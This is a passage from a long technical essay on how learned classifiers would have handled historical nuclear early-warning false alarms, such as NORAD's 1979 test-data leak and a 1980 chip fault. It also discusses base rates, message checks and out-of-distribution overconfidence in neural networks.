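The right threshold also depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Standley and colleagues account for this by multiplying each prior probability by the harm that a wrong decision would cause. If acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real attack were equally harmful, action in the worked example would require a likelihood ratio of at least 14,699, and the classifier's is only 990. But if leaving the bombers on the ground during a real attack is 1,000 times as harmful as starting their engines for nothing, the required ratio falls to about 15, which the classifier easily exceeds. It can therefore make sense to prepare the bombers on an alarm that is 94 per cent likely to be false. The same alarm would fall far short of justifying a missile launch, because a mistaken launch could itself start a nuclear war.

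### The filter for false satellite tracks

Public figures exist for one real learned program, the false-track filter for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Reim reports in the Aviation Week article *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. Northrop Grumman's algorithms would remove 80 per cent of the false tracks, leaving about 240 per real launch.

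The 80 per cent figure came from the developers before the software was finished. It appears in Kane's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, the Space Force's announcement of the 2022 contest that funded the project. The manufacturer's web page, Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, gives 70 per cent, which would leave 360. No public source confirms that the software has entered service.

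A filter that keeps every real track and removes 80 per cent of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 5. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds that a remaining track is real from 1:1,200 to 1:240. That could save operators a great deal of work, but the ratio is far lower than the 990 of the imaginary classifier in the worked example.

The filter's record of losing no real event is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The announcements do not give the number of real tracks among the more than 100,000 in the proof-of-concept study. If the study kept the operational ratio of 1 to 1,200, about 83 were real. Losing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a filter that discards as many as 1 in 28 real tracks. The developers may have included many more real tracks, however.

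Reim uses "false alarm" to mean a false track, which is much less serious than a warning of attack. Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. If 1 in 1,200 were real, that would be only five or six a month, and a real one might be a test or a missile fired in a regional war.

Success with common false tracks is also weak evidence of success with rare ones. At 6,500 tracks a month, a harmless event that occurs once in ten years makes up about 1 in 780,000 tracks. A study of 100,000 tracks would probably not include one, and the filter's score would be 80 per cent however well or badly it handled such an event. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET that the company has to add new weapons to the training scenarios as countries develop them. A harmless event that nobody has recorded would presumably have to be added too.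 Stengel also said that the filter would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would make the decision. That is a useful safeguard, but it may depend on the filter giving the rare event a doubtful score.

### How much testing a low error rate requires

The worked example assumed a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Proving that rate would take a long time, because engineers need about 3,000 harmless cases without an error before they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of classifying n harmless cases correctly would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 cases. If the classifier makes one mistake, engineers need more than 4,700 cases.

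From January 1979 to June 1980, the United States evaluated about 98 possible threats a year. Collecting 3,000 would have taken about 30 years at that pace, or 12 years at the 1983 pace. Proving a false-alarm rate of 1 in 16,000, at which half of all "attack" outputs would be right, would take nearly 500 years at the earlier pace.

A filter for ordinary satellite tracks is quite testable because routine events are common. The 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months the senators reviewed would have been enough for a test, and today's operators see 3,000 satellite tracks in about two weeks. But a classifier that correctly dismisses thousands of routine events may not handle the small group that people had already found worrying, which is the group in the worked example.

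The cases also have to be independent of one another and of the training data. A thousand recordings of sunlight on similar clouds provide little more evidence than a few. The cases should come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Borning pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. Records from quiet years might not predict the false-positive rate in a crisis, when an error would be most dangerous.

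Sensitivity is even harder to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier catches at least 99 per cent of attacks, engineers would need to test it on 299 attacks without a miss. They have only simulated attacks, so the test would measure how well the classifier recognises attacks as its builders imagine them.

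## Simulated attack data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack created for a test appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The fullest official account is a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter later that month. The memo is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified White House file.

### The alarm and the story of the wrong tape

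Brown wrote that a test scenario had entered the warning display by accident. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would have in a real attack. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data were false, so they started the procedures for a mass missile raid, and an officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

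Within about a minute, officers at several command posts had noticed anomalies. The most important was that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD launched ten fighters in response to the alarm, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

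Other sources differ from Brown on the details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data flowed for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD declared it was confident that no attack was under way. Brown may have stopped counting at the conference's judgement, and the foundation at NORAD's formal statement. A later posting by the National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, which is compatible with Brown's figure if most of them were land-based. The exact number hardly matters for the replay, since any of these figures would have meant an enormous attack.

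The sources conflict more seriously over the nuclear forces. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. Brown told Carter in his memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memo dates from within two weeks of the event, while Wright's article appeared 36 years later.

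Wright also repeats the best-known version of the cause, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. That version came from press reports based on Pentagon briefings, and it reached Moscow, where it prompted Leonid Brezhnev to write to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The story is right about the tape. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies, also mentions a test tape and explains that part of a recorded scenario had gone out to other commands. But the evidence does not support the claim that a technician loaded the wrong tape, since the data came from software that was then testing NORAD's computers.

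Nobody has explained how the data reached the live display. A NORAD review board, similar to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on the incident and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported in a covering letter to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not replicate the precise failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. This matters for the replay because a classifier's input would have depended on the route the data took.

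### An exercise resembles an attack by design

People who write exercises try to make the displays look as they would in a war, since officers who could recognise an exercise at a glance would be practising the wrong task. Engineers who test warning software have a similar aim. Exercise data that leak into a live system therefore closely resemble the training data of a classifier that learned about attacks from simulations. A detector added to flag inputs unlike the training data would not have flagged the exercise data in this case.

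The relevant likelihood ratio compares how probable the warning messages are in an attack with how probable they are when exercise data leaks into the live system. If the simulation is perfect, the messages are equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds of an attack rather than a leak depend only on the base rates.

Suppose, for illustration, that exercise data leak into the live system once every 5 years and that a real attack that looks the same occurs once every 100 years. Over a century there would be 20 leaks and one attack, so when the displays fill with missiles, the chance that the attack is real is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

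Information from outside the messages can shift these odds a great deal. Suppose announced tests run 5 per cent of the time and cause nine in ten leaks, while unannounced tests cause the rest and can happen at any hour. Knowing whether an announced test is under way then changes the odds more than any detail on the screen. A crisis that raises the chance of attack to 5 per cent over 30 days, as in the earlier example, also changes them.

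| What the officer knows | Odds | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about tests | 20 to 1 for a leak | 5% |
| An announced test is under way | About 360 to 1 for a leak | 0.3% |
| No announced test is under way | 2 to 1 for a leak | 33% |
| There is a crisis, and nothing is known about tests | 3 to 1 for an attack | 75% |

The messages are the same in every row, so the message classifier would give all four officers the same score.

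A further problem is that the classifier learned only to separate exercise messages, labelled "attack", from routine ones, labelled "no attack". Routine messages do not report 200 missiles, so the score for "attack" would be very close to 1. That score is reasonable for distinguishing an attack from a quiet night, but the officer needs to distinguish an attack from an exercise, and the classifier has no separate class for exercises.

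The builders might try adding leaked exercises to the training data in realistic proportions and labelling them "no attack". The score for "attack" would then fall to about 0.05, and the classifier would return "no attack". But it would do the same during a real attack, because the messages would be identical, and so would fail to warn of it. Adding a third class, "exercise", would make the output easier to understand but would not separate the two cases. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a program could most usefully display that the data fit an attack and an exercise equally well, so that someone finds out where the data came from.

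Real simulations have flaws, which might include overly regular intervals between launches or timestamps that don't match the actual time. Brown mentions "many quickly identifiable anomalies" but describes only the sensors that had detected nothing, so some of the other anomalies may have been visible in the data themselves. A person who knows what a real attack should look like can use such flaws to recognize a simulation. A learned classifier would need examples of real attacks to learn that these flaws occur only in exercises, and it has no such examples.

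### What each classifier would have done

The message classifier at SAC would have confirmed the attack. This is an inference, but the documents support it well. The information on NORAD's display appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, and NORAD's trained staff could not immediately identify it as false. They recognised the error largely by checking the sensors, which the classifier cannot do. It could have compared the messages with earlier ones and detected a sudden jump in the number of missiles, but a surprise attack would have produced the same jump. The inference would be wrong only if the messages contained one of the anomalies that Brown did not describe and the classifier had somehow learned to treat it as a sign that no attack was under way.

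In the present-day run, the training data include the 1979 incident, labelled "no attack", but this would help little. Suppose the data also contain 100 exercises with very similar messages, all labelled "attack". A classifier that cannot tell these apart does best in training by giving "attack" a score of about 0.99, the share of such messages with that label. It might instead memorise some accidental detail of the 1979 scenario. It would then label a repeat of that scenario "no attack", but would still label the next exercise to enter the live system "attack".

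A classifier trained on simulated attacks may even recognise exercise data better than a real attack, with its noise and surprises. The leaked scenario could come from the same software or planners as the training examples, and might be one of them. Suppose that 99% of leaked exercises would score above 0.9, but only 80% of real attacks. The likelihood ratio of attack to leak for a high score is then about 0.8. In the example with 20 leaks for each attack, a high score would raise the odds of a leak from 20 to 1 to about 25 to 1, so it would be weak evidence against an attack.

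A sensor classifier on a satellite or a submarine-warning radar would have correctly returned "no rocket" throughout, but this still counts as a miss because the test scenario never reached the classifier's input.

The result for the fusion classifier depends on where the test data entered. GAO and Hart and Goldwater both place the entry in the NORAD Computer System. That segment handled both processing and display, so the data could have entered before or after the point where the classifier combines the sensor inputs.

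If the test data had reached the classifier in the form of sensor messages, it would have treated them as readings from satellites and radars. If they had replaced the real readings, all the sensors would have appeared to agree, and the classifier would have confirmed the attack. Dual phenomenology would have offered no protection, since a single scenario would have supplied both kinds of evidence. If the real readings had continued to arrive alongside the false ones, the classifier would have received two contradictory reports from each sensor. Neither an attack nor normal conditions would produce that pattern, so training on ordinary examples of both would not have prepared the classifier for it. It might have abstained, but its response can't be predicted with confidence.

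If the simulated data entered after the sensor readings had been combined, close to the display, the classifier would have received only the real readings. It would have correctly returned "no launch" while the display showed a false attack, which is another miss.

The simulated data seems more likely to have entered the system before fusion than after it. The escaped software was there to test computers that process warnings, and engineers cannot test the processing by sending finished results to a screen. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an undated article by Smith from the Space Force base that supports Cheyenne Mountain, also describes hundreds of artificial launch messages from both radars and satellites. But the article is unreliable on other points. It reports that the command centres notified the President and that the Soviet Union raised its own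 readiness in response, whereas according to the declassified record the warning did not reach Carter. Because the review board could not reproduce the failure, the fusion classifier's verdict remains conditional, though "confirms" is the more probable outcome.

### Other test data that passed for real

Leaks of this kind were not confined to one computer centre or one country. Podvig describes two Soviet cases from the preceding two years.

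On 13 January 1978, the commander of an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting senior party official by running the operational computer in training mode, without telling the division or the army above the site. The training data contained a missile attack from China. The resulting alarm reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. A similar error occurred in March 1979, when the system processed an American missile trajectory intended for calibration as a real one. Neither case activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

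The 1978 case would have been harder for a classifier than the American one. The false data came from the radar site's own computer, so an officer who asked the site directly for its data might have received the same false attack again. Satellites could not have confirmed or ruled out the attack, because the early Soviet ones watched the American missile fields, not China. A fusion classifier would have had a report of an attack from one radar site and little or no data from other sensors to compare with it. A sensor classifier at the site could have helped only if the training mode inserted its simulated missiles at a later stage of processing than the raw echoes, which Podvig's account does not establish.

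Two more American cases followed on consecutive days, within four months of the November alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both. On 5 March 1980, technicians were testing a PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast that had not yet entered service. Two simulations ran without trouble. During a third, the radar's computer assigned one simulated target to the wrong category and reported it as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute after that simulation started.

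The next day's test involved a satellite ground station in Australia, the Pentagon, SAC and NORAD. The organisers had given all participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights to show that a test was in progress, and opened a telephone line between them. Two hours into the test, someone at the Australian station set a switch to the wrong position, and test data was sent out as real data. In the file, the Joint Staff's draft blames the operator who threw the switch, but a memo by the Pentagon's head of research says a station in Colorado had ordered the wrong position. NORAD again held a missile display conference, and no forces reacted.

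People recognised both errors almost immediately because they knew about the tests. A general was monitoring each test from NORAD, and on 6 March everyone on the line knew that simulated missiles were about to appear. Their situation matched the second row of the table above, where the odds overwhelmingly favour a leak. In January 1978, by contrast, the higher Soviet command centres did not know about the demonstration because the commander had not told them.

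The two March cases differ for the classifiers. The fusion classifier has a list of working sensors, and a radar that had not entered service should not have been on it, so the classifier could have rejected the single target of 5 March for a sound reason. On 6 March the data came from a working satellite station through the normal channel. If there were many simulated launches, the fusion classifier would probably have confirmed an attack in the minutes before any radar could have been expected to detect the missiles.

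These five cases are also evidence about the base rates. The figure of one leak every 5 years was invented, but the United States alone had three between November 1979 and March 1980. For that period, the odds in favour of a leak would have been better than 20 to 1, at least among alarms that looked like exercises.

### Labels, separate computers and their limits

Since the content of the messages cannot distinguish a perfect exercise from an attack, the system has to rely on their provenance, the record of where data originated and what has handled them since. The simplest method is to label each message "live" or "test" when it is created. A stronger method would use cryptographic signatures: each sensor would sign its readings with a secret key, and the warning centre would ignore anything without a valid signature. A test computer without a key could not then produce data that passed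 for a satellite's.

Such a scheme would probably have prevented the November 1979 alarm, if the scenario came from a separate program imitating the sensors. It would have done less in the other cases, because a signature proves only which machine sent a message, and that machine can also sign a simulation. The Soviet site's training mode ran on the operational computer, which would have held the real key. On 5 March 1980 the radar's own software confused a simulated target with a real one, and on 6 March the switch separating test data from live data was in the wrong position.

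Labels can also mislead a learned classifier. All its examples of attacks are simulated, so if the labels stay in the training data, every attack is labeled "test". The classifier would then learn that "test" is a sign of an attack, the opposite of what its designers want. They would have to remove the labels before training and handle them with a fixed rule outside the classifier. If that rule silently discards everything marked "test", a switch in the wrong position could hide a real attack.

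The other remedy is to keep test computers separate from live ones. NORAD staff told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but the request had failed for lack of funds. Brown's first correction was only a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. According to the memo to Carter, this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. The rule was too narrow to prevent the two leaks of March 1980, which entered by other routes.

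Funding for a separate facility then arrived. GAO put its cost at $16 million and described it as a functional equivalent of the computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, at a different site in Colorado Springs. Hart and Goldwater reported that it was electrically and physically separate and had begun operating on 29 September 1980. GAO concluded that this type of false alert "should not recur", because engineers no longer tested software on the live system.

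That conclusion holds for software development, where the November 1979 error occurred, but not for tests of the whole chain, which have to include the real sensors, links and command posts. A separate building in Colorado Springs would not have prevented the error at the Australian ground station. According to Smith, a unit established after the 1979 alarm now reconfigures the operational systems so that they can take part in tests and exercises safely. It does this about 150 times a year, each time with at least six people and a conference call among all participants. A learned classifier would add to this work, because its builders would want to run simulated attacks through the live chain after each retraining.

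Smith reports that no incident has occurred in any test the unit has overseen since 1980. Even 30 years without a leak, however, would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one leak every 10 years. At that rate, if a real attack came every 100 years, the odds would still be 10 to 1 that a convincing attack on the screens was a leaked exercise. If the precautions have instead cut the rate to one leak every 1,000 years, the same display would have a 91 per cent chance of being a real attack. Officers would then be right to take it much more seriously than their predecessors did in 1979, but they would also find it harder to dismiss the rare exercise that did leak.

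## A failed chip in the message link, June 1980

In November 1979, false data entered NORAD's warning computers. In June 1980, those computers worked correctly and found no attack, but a failed chip altered the messages that carried their results to other command posts. Better analysis could not have prevented this alarm, because the error arose after the analysis.

### How zeros became missiles

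NORAD constantly tested its links to the other command posts by sending filler messages. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, including fields for the numbers of submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles. On a quiet day those fields contained zeros.

NORAD's main computer analysed the sensor data. A communications multiplexer, a device with its own minicomputer, then formatted the result for transmission and added information that the receiving posts needed to interpret it. A circuit board passed the minicomputer's output to the line. On 7 June 1980, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that the minicomputer itself had malfunctioned (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Ten days later, a Pentagon press release traced the fault to one integrated circuit on the circuit board (included in the record of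 a congressional hearing, House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). The later account is more specific and probably more reliable.

The chip replaced some zeros with 2s, and the affected fields and posts varied at random. A field containing 000 could become 002, 200 or 220. The chip was a 74175, a standard part that stores four bits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. That may be why 2s appeared, though this is an inference from the part number, and the investigators did not report it.

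NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so the people best qualified to judge a warning saw no sign of an attack while SAC's screen showed one.

### What the displays showed

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. It disappeared before anyone acted, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no indication of a launch. Within two minutes of the first reading, SAC's duty officer nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, as his instructions required. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed in their aircraft. More missiles appeared at SAC and then at the Pentagon, where the duty officer called a missile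 display conference. Soon afterwards a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

According to the press release, military staff recognised the indications as false within two or three minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first reading. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and the National Security Archive notes that it stayed in the air for several hours.

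The false missile readings returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Budura (1980) recorded in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, that the conference ended within two minutes but the false readings continued for another ten.

| Time | SAC | Pentagon | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 |
| 3 June, first minute | 2, then 200 | None | None |
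| 3 June, after 6 minutes | 2,020 | None | None |
| 3 June, after 12 minutes | Not recorded | 200 | None |
| 6 June, first seconds | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

Two of these numbers, 9,000 and 6, contain no 2. Turning a 0 into a 9 (1001) or a 6 (0110) would take two wrong bits, so the official explanation of random 2s seems incomplete.

### Whether anyone reproduced the fault

Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to make the error recur, and that on 6 June "the mistake was reproduced". But according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement.

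Both statements can be true, because the senators describe false messages recurring in the whole system, while Brown describes a single suspected chip. An intermittent fault may well not recur when engineers look for it, and the Archive also suggests that later attempts may have failed. It is unclear whether NORAD's efforts caused the second alarm or the chip happened to fail again during them.

The evidence that the chip was at fault is therefore strong but circumstantial. In *False Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memo of 2 August, Brown wrote that the analysis had "all but convinced" the investigators, although nobody knew what had physically gone wrong inside the circuit. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause. The replay doesn't depend on which part of the message equipment failed, because the sensors and the main computer worked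 without error.

### What each classifier would have done

The fusion classifier, like the sensor classifier, would have missed the fault, because the failed chip came after it in the chain. It would have correctly returned "no launch".

The fusion classifier's answer would still have had to reach the other command posts, presumably through the same multiplexer. Programmers often number classes from zero. If 0 stood for "no launch", 1 for "launch without attack" and 2 for "attack", the wrong bit that turned 000 into 200 could also have turned a correct "no launch" into "attack". Engineers would not have detected this error by measuring the classifier's accuracy at its own output.

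The message classifier at SAC would have received the false data. In the period run, the training data end on 2 June 1980. The first reading, of two missiles, resembles neither the routine messages full of zeros nor the exercises with many missiles, so the classifier might have abstained. A reading of 200 submarine-launched missiles is a plausible attack, and the test scenario of November 1979 had contained about as many, so a classifier that scored each message separately would very probably have confirmed the attack 18 seconds into the incident.

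The whole sequence is much less plausible. Within about six minutes the missile count at SAC went from 2 to 200, back to zero and then to 2,020, and the reported missiles changed from submarine-launched to intercontinental. Because the message classifier can compare each message with earlier ones, it might have abstained once the first 200 missiles vanished, though the crews had already started their engines by then. But its training data would have contained almost no vanishing missiles apart from the six seconds on 28 May, so nobody can say how it would have scored them.

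The classifier at SAC also had no access to the other posts' displays. In a real attack, NORAD would send the same assessment to every post, so the counts should agree apart from short delays. If, for illustration, the posts disagreed widely in 9 out of 10 chip faults but in only 1 out of 1,000 real attacks, wide disagreement would be 900 times as likely in a fault as in an attack. The command posts rejected the data because their counts disagreed, no sensor had detected an attack, and the pattern of the counts was illogical.

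In the present-day run, the classifier could learn that this fault tends to produce 2s. Only seven of the 999 possible non-zero counts in a three-digit field consist entirely of 0s and 2s. If the fault produced each of the seven equally often and attacks of every size were equally likely, a reading of 200 would be about 143 times as probable under the fault as under an attack. The classifier might then reject 200 for a sound reason. This pattern would not help it with the six missiles on the Pentagon's display on 6 June, or with another chip that wrote 4s.

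### A check that needs no training

A simple calculation can detect this kind of fault without any information about attacks. Suppose the sender divides the number in a field by 97 and transmits the remainder with it. The remainder for 000 is 0. If the chip then changes the field to 200 but not the remainder, the receiver's computer divides 200 by 97, gets a remainder of 6 instead of 0, and discards the message.

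A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, applies the same idea to a whole message. It treats the message as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed number, using arithmetic without carrying, which suits computers. An n-bit CRC has 2^n possible remainders, so about 1 in 2^n random corruptions goes undetected, or 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit CRC. With a well-chosen divisor, the check also detects every burst of errors spanning n bits or fewer.

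Engineers can calculate these rates before any fault occurs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a learned classifier lets through fewer than 1 in 65,536 corrupted messages, they would have to test it on about 196,000 corrupted messages without a single error. If a fault persists, a corrupted message can still get past a CRC. If a link sent one randomly corrupted message every second for 33 minutes, the chance that at least one passed a 16-bit check would be about 3 per cent. With a 32-bit check, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2 million.

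The position of the check matters as much as its strength. Borning wrote that the system used none of the standard error-detection methods for these messages. According to Brown's more precise August memo, simple checks existed, but the computers removed and restored them as messages moved through the system. In the example above, a computer after the faulty chip would have calculated a new remainder of 6 for the false 200, and SAC's computer would have accepted the message. The sender has to attach the check before the message reaches any equipment that might corrupt it, and only the final receiver should remove it.

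Brown also warned that bursts of errors could still pass even if the simple checks were carried all the way through. A parity bit, one of the simplest checks, records only whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so it misses two wrong bits.

A CRC shows only that a message arrived as the sender's computer wrote it. The false data from the simulated attack of November 1979 would have passed this check because the equipment transmitted them unchanged.

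### The repairs of 1980

Brown gave three causes in the August memo: the circuit failed, the software had too little error detection, and NORAD's staff had no way to inspect what they were sending. He thought correcting any one of these beforehand would have either prevented the alarms or helped people resolve them faster.

After the 3 June alarm, programmers first installed software to intercept false data, but it did not stop another alarm on 6 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, giving up some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Brown kept the main system out of normal use for a further three months so that engineers could add a CRC, and approved its return on 6 November.

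Replacing only the failed chip would have left the system open to similar failures. Brown counted 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, all of commercial rather than military quality. If each board failed in this way only once in 1,000 years, one of them would fail about every 22 months.

Technicians also fitted monitors to the outgoing lines. These set off a visible and audible alarm at NORAD whenever a warning message went to SAC or the Pentagon, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. The command centres kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

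The change of message format was probably the most effective repair for its cost. NORAD had been sending blank attack reports, in which one wrong bit could turn a report of no missiles into a report of 200. It replaced them with standard communications test messages, which had no field for missiles, so the same error would only spoil a line test.

### Similar faults around learned models

Companies that run large learned models have documented cases in which the hardware or software around a model corrupted its results. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and other software then selects one. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical replies. OpenAI traced the fault to this selection step in its incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), explaining that low-level programs had produced wrong results on certain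 configurations of graphics processors.

Anthropic described a comparable case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A faulty server configuration occasionally gave high probabilities to text fragments that should rarely appear, so some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A separate fault in the software that compiles the model's calculations sometimes made the model choose the wrong fragment. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, which made it as hard to trace as the fault in NORAD's chip.

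Processors can also make arithmetic errors without warning. Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files at Facebook to one processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The software treated the affected files as empty and left them out.

A CRC attached to the finished output would have detected none of these errors, because the software would have calculated it from a result that was already wrong. A warning classifier would therefore also need a second computer, preferably of a different design, to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Engineers could also regularly run examples with known answers through the live classifier. But to test whether it could still return "attack", they would have to put simulated attacks into the live system, where they could be mistaken for real ones,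 as happened in November 1979.

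## Why classifiers can be confident about inputs unlike their training data

In 1983 and 1995, unlike in the two American cases, a sensor classifier would have received the misleading data. The data came from events its builders had probably not planned for, so its output would have depended on how it handled out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind missing from the training data. Learned classifiers often give such inputs high confidence scores, partly because of the formula that produces the scores.

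### How a classifier calculates its score

Most learned classifiers today are neural networks. A network first calculates a raw number for each class, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed range. A formula called softmax then converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw number for class k, K is the number of classes, and e is about 2.718.

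Suppose the sensor classifier calculates raw numbers of 4 for "missile", 1 for "other rocket" and 0 for "no rocket" for an ordinary missile launch. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so "missile" scores 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. Now suppose an unfamiliar, harmless source matches all three classes badly and gets −4, −7 and −8. The exponentials are much smaller but in the same proportions, so "missile" again scores 0.94 and both inputs pass the 0.9 threshold.

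Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. It divides 100 per cent among the known classes and leaves nothing for "none of these". A score of 0.94 for "missile" therefore means that the input fits that class much better than the alternatives, though it may still fit it poorly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. The network may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, because training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

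The sensor classifier's "no rocket" class may not solve this problem, because the classifier learns that class from particular examples, such as fires and eruptions. Li and colleagues tested a similar catch-all class by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the catch-all class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. By analogy, the sensor classifier would probably reject an unfamiliar heat source that resembled a forest fire, but might not reject one that resembled a rocket plume.

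### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the scores from ReLU networks, a common type, become more lopsided as inputs become stranger. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

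For any input, some of these units are active and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, each raw number is a linear function of the input. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns, each covering one region of the possible inputs. Multiplying all the values in an input by a steadily increasing factor can move it from one region to another. Because the regions are convex, the input cannot re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, each raw number changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless the leading classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the top score approaches 1.

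Suppose the raw numbers in that last region are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 times the factor. The top class then scores 0.87 at a factor of 10, 0.98 at 20 and more than 0.9999 at 50, even though the more extreme inputs contain no new evidence for that class.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, as do readings from an infrared detector or a radar receiver. Even when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

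Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. It does not help here because the gaps between those numbers still grow without limit. Abstaining when the top score is below 0.9 does not help either, because these scores are above 0.9.

Other designs avoid the problem. An older type, the radial basis function network, compares each input with stored examples, and Hein and colleagues showed that its scores become nearly equal far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score provably exceeds all the others far from the data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that layer normalisation, a rescaling step in many current networks, keeps the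 raw numbers within bounds however extreme the input. Their main proof covers infinitely wide networks, and they checked the result on small ones. Bounded raw numbers can still give a high score. In a three-class network, a lead of 5 over both other classes is enough for 0.99.

The ReLU theorem proves that a high score does not measure familiarity, but it does not predict what every network built in 2026 will do with extreme inputs. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs that are less extreme. One network in the 2018 experiments, trained on ten kinds of object, averaged 95 per cent confidence on new photographs of those objects and 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes.

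### Inputs far from the data, near it and overlapping it

Researchers sort out-of-distribution inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes how OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, does this. A "far" input differs plainly from the known classes, such as a close-up of woven cloth shown to a classifier trained on photographs of dogs. A "near" input resembles a known class without belonging to it, such as a wolf shown to the same classifier. Sunlight reflected from clouds could be a near input for a classifier that reads infrared satellite images, because it can produce a bright patch like a rocket plume's.

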